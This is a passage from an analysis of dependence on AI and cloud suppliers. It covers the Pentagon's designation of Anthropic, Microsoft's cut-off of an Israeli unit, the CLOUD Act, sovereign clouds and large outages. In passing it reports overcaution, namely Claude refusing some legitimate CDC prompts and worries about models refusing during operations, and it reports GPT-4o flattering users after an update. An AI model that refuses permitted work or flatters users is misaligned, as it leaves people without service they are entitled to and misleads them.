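The department's justification was a four-page memorandum that relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its model after deployment. The government later retreated from this claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it was undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. The company could not directly see how the department used Claude, and its restrictions existed only in contracts. Claude Gov contained a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block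 anything.

Anthropic could still influence the model before delivery, through training, and could decline to supply the next version. Training matters because it affects which prompts a model refuses. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the court found no sign of malice. But a similar refusal during a military operation could be far more serious, and cutting the network connection would not prevent it.

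Two courts reached different conclusions, and both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had issued separate designations under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials were punishing the company for criticising them.

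On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Katsas's concern is reasonable if it refers to refusals built into the model's weights, but there was no evidence that Anthropic could shut the model down remotely. Any developer's model might refuse a request unexpectedly, so the concern is not specific to Anthropic. Anthropic differed in insisting on two limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Yet commanders can plan around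 a limit written in a contract more easily than around one they discover in use. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic made the request on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

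### Microsoft, an Israeli military unit and the International Criminal Court

Cloud providers can also cut off a customer on their own initiative. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft Azure. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

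Microsoft said it had not read the ministry's data during its review, because of its privacy commitments to customers. It examined its own business records instead, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These supported parts of the newspapers' reporting by showing that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft could not tell from its records what the recordings contained or what officers did with them.

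The review shows that a provider can act without reading a customer's text, but Microsoft acted only after journalists had done much of the investigation. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first articles, weeks before the cut-off. If the unit had used its own servers, Microsoft would have had even less to examine. Microsoft had acknowledged in May that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines.

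The case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague is less clear. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which barred American companies from providing him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection.

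These versions of events are partly compatible, because one official can lose an account while the institution keeps its service. They leave open whether Microsoft or the court's own administrators disabled the account, and how much choice the court had. Either way, an employee whose account was disabled would also lose access to any AI service that required it for login, even if the organisation ran the model on its own premises.

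### What the CLOUD Act allows

Sanctions and export controls can stop an American company from serving a European customer. People often cite the US CLOUD Act as the source of this risk, but the Act concerns disclosure of data and gives nobody the power to stop a service.

Under the CLOUD Act, an American investigator might obtain a customer's stored prompts as follows:

1. The investigator obtains a warrant or another valid order for the data of a particular account.
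2. The provider checks whether it controls the data, wherever it is stored.
3. The provider may ask a court to cancel or narrow the order. The Act created a special procedure for conflicts with foreign law, but only for countries with an agreement with the United States, such as the UK and Australia. The EU has none, so a provider there has to rely on older legal principles about respecting other countries' laws.
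4. If the challenge fails, the provider hands over what it has. The Act does not require it to be able to decrypt the data.

EU data protection law, however, generally recognises a foreign order for personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, although other grounds for a transfer may apply. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft France executive, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened.

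### What sovereign clouds change

Sellers of sovereign clouds respond to these risks by changing who works on the service, who holds the encryption keys, who owns the operator and who supplies the updates.

AWS runs its European Sovereign Cloud through a separate German company, with staff who live in the EU. It designed the service to keep running if connections to the rest of the world fail, and it gives the European staff a copy of the source code. These measures would help if someone in the United States ordered a remote shutdown. But Amazon owns the German company, so an American order to Amazon could still put the European managers in a difficult position.

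Microsoft offers European customers a system in which staff living in Europe approve and monitor remote access by engineers elsewhere. Customers can also keep encryption keys on their own hardware. A provider that holds only encrypted files can't hand over readable ones. But a model has to process readable text, so customer-held keys protect stored contracts much better than they protect a prompt about those contracts, unless the service also uses confidential computing.

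Ventures such as S3NS involve a larger change in ownership. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's technology. France's SecNumCloud security standard limits any one non-European shareholder to 24 percent of a cloud provider, and all non-European shareholders together to 39 percent. An American order to Google would not give Google access to S3NS's machines. But Google could still stop supplying new software, leaving S3NS to maintain an increasingly outdated system.

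None of these changes puts a closed model under European control. A European operator that offers Claude or GPT still needs the developer's permission to run it. In June 2026 the American order went to the model developer, so a European-owned operator would have offered little protection.

The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is partly a response to this dependence. The European Commission announced its plans in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to secure EU-based cloud capacity for highly critical uses. More data centres would help with the shortage of places to run models, but would not reduce American control if AWS and Microsoft operated them. Purchasing rules for public bodies could do more to reduce that control.

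The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025 for its own purchases, shows what such rules could look like. It grades providers on eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, operations and supply chain. Minimum grades are more useful than an average, because a service with excellent staff and key management can still fail if it depends on one foreign licence. But strict minimums could leave a ministry without the best closed models.

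### Hidden dependencies of a local model

Private hosting on the customer's premises seems to avoid most of these problems, but a model hosted there can still stop working because of something outside the building.

| Dependency | How it can interrupt a local model | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote login | The supplier's staff stop or change the model | Close the connection and train its own operators |
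| Staff accounts | An outside identity service refuses logins | Keep local accounts for emergencies |
| Licence check | The software stops when it cannot renew its licence | Negotiate a long licence that needs no connection |
| Encryption keys | The weights stay locked after a restart | Hold the keys, if the developer agrees |
| Start-up downloads | A server cannot restart without files from outside | Store copies on site |
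| Remote safety filter | Requests fail, or pass unchecked | Run the filter locally |
| Updates | Security flaws remain, or an update changes the model | Keep tested versions and approve each update |
| Repairs | Nobody can replace a failed chip | Buy spare parts |

In a hypothetical case, a hospital in Lyon runs a licensed model on its own servers. On 1 March, an export order stops its American supplier from cooperating with it. Staff cannot log in the next morning because they do so through an American identity service. An administrator restores access with local accounts, and the model works until its monthly licence expires on 31 March. With a three-year licence it would have kept running, but by June the hospital might have had a known security flaw and nobody to fix it.

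The hospital could have found most of these problems beforehand by disconnecting the servers, restarting them and using the model for longer than the licence period. The restart matters because a running server may hold keys in memory that it cannot obtain again. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for spreading inference across many operators' machines, makes a related point about location rules, which have to hold during retries, logging and emergency fallback as well as normal operation. The Lyon hospital's data would not always stay local if its software sent prompts to a public cloud whenever the hospital's own server was busy.

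Amazon's on-premises Claude fails the first item on the list because AWS operates the machines. An air-gapped copy of Gemini avoids remote login but still depends on Google for new versions. A hospital that runs Ergo from its own copy of the weights, with its own staff and accounts, can remove almost every dependency except repairs. Local hosting therefore gives independence in some arrangements, but the server's location is never the main reason. Even a hospital that runs Ergo this way remains subject to French courts and regulators, which can order it to stop using the model.

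### Whether the power to cut off a customer is a safeguard or a threat

The main argument for leaving developers this power is that they can stop misuse nobody anticipated. If a thief is using a stolen key to attack hospitals, Anthropic or AWS can close the account in minutes. No one can cut off a thief who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. A cut-off can also be reversed, unlike a release of weights. Customers had Fable back within three weeks, and if the reported bypass had been as serious as officials feared, the cut-off might have prevented real attacks.

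The same power can also harm customers who have done nothing wrong. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls it "private governance" when a company's contracts and technical decisions set conditions that the people affected can hardly negotiate. He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and those affected cannot effectively challenge them.

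Most customers in June were not in that position, because they could replace Fable with Opus 4.8 or another developer's model. But the process was opaque. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had not published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Customers also had no quick way to challenge the directive. All four conditions could have held at once for a hospital that had spent months testing Fable and had no approved substitute.

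The evidence behind the order also looks weak in hindsight. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Kimi K2.7 belongs to an open-weight family, which no government can recall. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat its test. Amazon, whose report led to the withdrawal, also had conflicting interests because it sells Claude, owns part of Anthropic and develops competing models. Fortune could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to run the tests.

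Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would guard against arbitrary government orders better than against a developer's own decisions. In the Pentagon dispute, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A contract could make such help a duty. For example, it could require the developer to keep the existing version available for six months when the two sides disagree about terms, while still allowing immediate suspension for a stolen key or an active attack.

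Narrower cut-offs would also help. Anthropic cut off Americans' access to Fable only because it could not tell which users were foreign. Google introduced a more precise method for its Gemini models in November 2026. An application firm can attach an anonymous identifier for each end user to its requests. Google can then trace a violation to one person and is less likely to act against the firm's entire project. The identifiers show Google which requests come from the same person, and a firm that withholds them for privacy accepts a greater risk that one abusive user will cause all the others to lose access.

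## Outages and failures shared by many customers

The American order of June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 away from every customer at once, and a software fault can do the same by accident. A shared failure is a single fault that interrupts or corrupts a service for many customers at the same time, because they all depend on the component that failed. If a hospital's own server breaks down, only that hospital is affected, but 200 hospitals could lose their triage tools in the same minute if all the tools use one login service that fails, even if the hospitals have never heard of it.

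### What can fail, and which backup helps

| What fails | What customers lose | Backup most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre region | Machines and data in one area | A copy in another region |
| Control plane | Logins, changes and new machines, while running machines may continue | Spare machines that are already running, or another provider |
| Software suite | Email, documents and the AI assistants that work on them | Another vendor's tools, with their own copies of the files |
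| Model used by many | Correct answers, or any answers, wherever the model runs | A different model |

Failures of buildings and power supplies are the easiest to prepare for. On 10 January 2026 a power interruption hit one zone, a separate part of an Azure region in Washington state. Computing and storage were back in about two hours, but some newly created machines had trouble for more than seven hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*. A customer with a second copy of its service in another zone had a good chance of staying online. Software problems caused the two largest recent outages, and spare buildings gave much less protection against them.

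### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

The outage began in AWS's northern Virginia region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October and lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service. The fault was in the software that maintains its entry in the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

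One program plans which machines the database's name should point to, and other programs carry out its plans. One of those other programs was running late and replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up. This left the database's name with no address, so programs that used the database could not find it.

AWS restored the address in under three hours. But the AWS service that starts rented servers, which like many others keeps records in DynamoDB, was slow to recover. Amazon said AWS temporarily limited how many new servers customers could start. Servers already running mostly kept working, though some lost connections. A company with a private model on one of them could probably have kept using it if the rest of its software did not need DynamoDB. If that server had crashed, the company might have waited hours to replace it.

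Converge Digest reported that the outage affected more than 75 AWS services, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run their own models. Users also lost access to ChatGPT, the AI search engine Perplexity and Amazon's Alexa+ assistant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). OpenAI ran its models mainly on the machines of companies other than Amazon at the time, so ChatGPT's model may not have been the part that failed.

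### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Outlook email, Teams meetings, Office and the Copilot assistant. Many customers could not use much of it for 23 hours and 50 minutes from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, according to the times from Microsoft's final report in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft's own account of the cause runs as follows:

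1. In July it installed an update on its gateway servers, which receive customers' traffic and pass it on. Under heavy load, a fault in the update made tasks wait for one another until a server ran out of memory and processing power.
2. Tests missed the fault because they focused on weaker machines, and it does more damage on newer ones with more processor cores.
3. On 11 November Teams traffic moved automatically to the gateways that also handle Outlook's email. Nearly 14 percent of their capacity was already out of service.
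4. The next morning North American traffic peaked and servers began to fail. Automatic systems sent their traffic to healthy servers, which then hit the same fault.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point, according to Microsoft's preliminary findings. Such a failure spreads because the working servers have to take on the traffic of the failed ones. If 14 of 100 servers are out, each of the others carries about 16 percent more traffic than usual. If 80 are out, each of the remaining 20 would have to carry five times its usual traffic.

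In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) attributed it to planned maintenance and said that the combination would have been harmless without the fault. Microsoft is customers' only source for either explanation, but both reports identify the July update as the cause.

The fault's age also made it harder to remove. Engineers usually undo the latest change when a service breaks, but this change was months old, so undoing recent updates didn't help. When servers came back, waiting traffic overwhelmed them and they failed again. Microsoft began installing a fix about 15 hours after recognising the problem, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

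Copilot failed along with email during Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage. Problems were also reported with the Microsoft 365 connectors that ChatGPT and Claude use to read a customer's messages and files (Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*). The models could still answer questions. A law firm running a model on its own servers would also have had trouble reading its contracts if they were in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, which the outage also affected.

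Richard Ford of the security company Integrity360 said the outage also stopped customers from viewing alerts in Microsoft's security portal, although protection continued in the background (Kitson (2026), in *Microsoft 365 services remain offline in global outage*). A company that used another vendor for monitoring would still have been able to watch its own systems.

The number of people affected is uncertain. Downdetector, a website where people report problems, received more than 7.7 million reports about Microsoft services in 60 hours, according to Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*. Kehoe works for Ookla, which runs the site. One person can file several reports and most people file none, so this is not a count of users. People can also blame the wrong company. Reports about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably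 because senders whose messages to Outlook bounced thought Gmail was broken. The effects on particular organisations are firmer evidence. Some UK hospitals rescheduled procedures, and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing.

### How much a second service helps

A service with 99.9 percent availability is down for 0.1 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 8.76 hours. If a customer has two such services and they fail independently, both are down together for

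0.001 × 0.001 × 8,760 hours = 0.00876 hours, or about 32 seconds a year.

If a fifth of each service's downtime comes from a component they share, such as a login system, that component stops both at once for 0.2 × 8.76 = 1.75 hours a year. The remaining faults are independent and overlap for only about 20 seconds a year. The joint downtime is therefore about 200 times longer than if all faults were independent, and buying a third service that uses the same login system would hardly reduce it.

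The calculation also assumes that the customer can switch instantly. If the 8.76 hours come in four outages and switching takes half an hour each time, the customer is still down for two hours a year. A single year can also be much worse than the average. The AWS outage alone lasted as long as the total downtime that 99.9 percent availability allows over about 20 months, and the Microsoft outage lasted as long as it allows over nearly 33 months.

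Azure had an eight-hour outage the week after AWS's in October 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. This gives some support to keeping two clouds, since a company with working copies on each could have kept running both times. A company that had rushed to move from AWS to Azure after the first outage could have been affected by both.

### Why a backup can fail, and what it costs

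To keep running when its first cloud fails, a customer needs a working copy of its systems in a second cloud, not just an account there. The copy needs current data, its own permissions, a login that works without the first cloud, and AI chips. Spare AI chips are scarce even in normal times, and during a long outage many customers try to move at once. This rush could overload the second provider, much as Microsoft's automatic rerouting overloaded its healthy servers.

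A customer that runs a model on its own premises avoids the rush for chips but may still use the same software as everyone else. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, many of them in customers' own buildings. A hospital running its own model on its own servers would have lost both if those servers ran CrowdStrike's software on Windows.

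Keeping a full backup ready can cost as much as the original service. A hypothetical insurer pays $1.2 million a year for reserved model capacity and loses $50,000 for every hour without it. At 99.9 percent availability, it expects to lose $438,000 a year. If a full backup were also down for a fifth of that time, it would save about $350,000 a year but cost another $1.2 million, so the insurer should not buy it.

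The insurer might do better with a backup one-fifth the size, used only for urgent claims, which would cost $240,000 a year. If urgent claims account for three-quarters of the losses, the backup would save about $263,000. The remaining $23,000 is too little to pay the engineers who keep it working. Alternatively, the insurer could open an account with a managed service that charges only for use. An idle account costs almost nothing, but the provider reserves no capacity for it and may turn requests away when the insurer needs the backup.

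A hospital that uses a model for emergency triage would weigh this differently, since its losses from an outage are not mainly financial. Its cheapest backup may be to have nurses keep practising triage without the model.

### When many customers use the same model

A model can also fail while every server is working, as GPT-4o did when an OpenAI update made it flatter users. Using a second cloud does not protect customers from such a fault if that cloud runs the same version, because the fault is in the model's weights.

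Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects 5 percent of good applicants. If three banks use different models with this error rate, and the errors are independent, all three will reject 0.05³ of good applicants, or one in 8,000. If the three banks use the same model in the same way, all three will reject the same one in 20. Each bank's error rate is unchanged, but many more good applicants can't get a loan from any of the three.

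In practice the banks would give the model different instructions and data, so their errors would not match completely. Models from different developers would not be fully independent either, because developers train on much of the same public text. A shared error is also harder for a bank to notice than an outage. Staff see a blank screen at once, but a wrongly rejected applicant looks like any other rejected applicant. Comparing decisions with another bank that uses the same model would only make the mistake look correct.

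*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine, Peltonen and colleagues, December 2025) treats concentration among AI suppliers and uniformity among models as separate dangers. It was written by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. Concentration leaves banks with suppliers they cannot easily replace, while uniformity could lead banks to misjudge the same risk and sell the same assets together, pushing prices down further. Persuading banks to spread one model over three clouds would therefore reduce the first danger but not the second. The paper describes ways AI could cause or worsen a crisis but does not estimate how likely one is.

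### Rules for the financial sector's critical suppliers

A bank choosing a backup has little reason to consider more than its own losses, even though an outage does extra harm when its competitors fail at the same time and customers cannot pay through any of them. Financial regulators therefore have a case for supervising shared suppliers directly, in addition to each bank's own arrangements.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, assess whether they depend too heavily on any one, and plan how to leave those that support critical work. The Act also lets EU supervisors oversee the most important suppliers. In November 2025 they named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. No independent model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on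 the list.

The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend their use of it. This threat is not very credible against a hyperscaler, because carrying it out would cause the kind of disruption the Act is meant to prevent.

The UK's regime took longer to reach any supplier. Parliament created it in 2023, but the first four designations took effect only on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They cover the Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS companies that serve Europe, and Oracle's British company. Regulators can demand information from these suppliers, test their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. Under the rules published in 2024, regulators can also order a formal review of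 a supplier's operations, and suppliers must cooperate during incidents (Claims Journal, 2024).

The regime covers only services that matter to the whole financial sector, and banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The Microsoft outage came four months after the designations, which is too soon to judge the regime, but it gives regulators a reason to ask whether a supplier tests its updates on the same machines that carry customers' traffic.

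There is a larger gap in the oversight of AI models. If 20 British banks used Claude through Bedrock, the regulators would oversee AWS but not Anthropic, even though Anthropic would have to correct a fault in the model's weights. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The law doesn't limit the number of designations, so the government could designate AI firms without a new Act.

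### Whether customers would do better on their own

Defenders of large providers can argue that most customers would run their own systems less reliably. A hyperscaler has engineers on duty all night and spare machines in several buildings, while a small hospital may have two technicians and nobody on duty overnight. If 100 hospitals each ran a server with 99.5 percent availability, each server would be down for 43.8 hours a year, for a total of 4,380 hours. Moving to a cloud service with 99.9 percent availability would cut that total to 876 hours.

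Evidence that cloud hosting reduces outages overall is patchy because cloud providers and organisations that run their own servers do not publish comparable records. AWS promises a public summary after any failure with broad and significant effects and keeps it available for at least five years. Few hospitals publish anything when one of their own servers fails. Large cloud outages are therefore far more visible than the many small ones they may have replaced, so people who judge by the news will underrate the cloud's reliability.

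Microsoft's email software offers one rough comparison between self-hosting and hosting by the provider. In March 2021 hackers used flaws in Exchange Server, which customers run themselves, to break into tens of thousands of organisations. Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs, did not have those flaws. In November 2026 a fault affected Exchange Online but not customers running their own mail servers, because it was specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online and absent from standard Windows.

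Even if the reply is right about the average customer, it does not settle whether so many should depend on one provider. In the example, the 100 hospitals have a fifth of the downtime they had before, but they may now all be down at once. That hardly matters for a tool that summarises old letters, so the hospitals should take the more reliable service for that job. Shared outages are much more serious for emergency triage, because a hospital that loses its system can send ambulances to the next hospital only if that hospital's system is still working.
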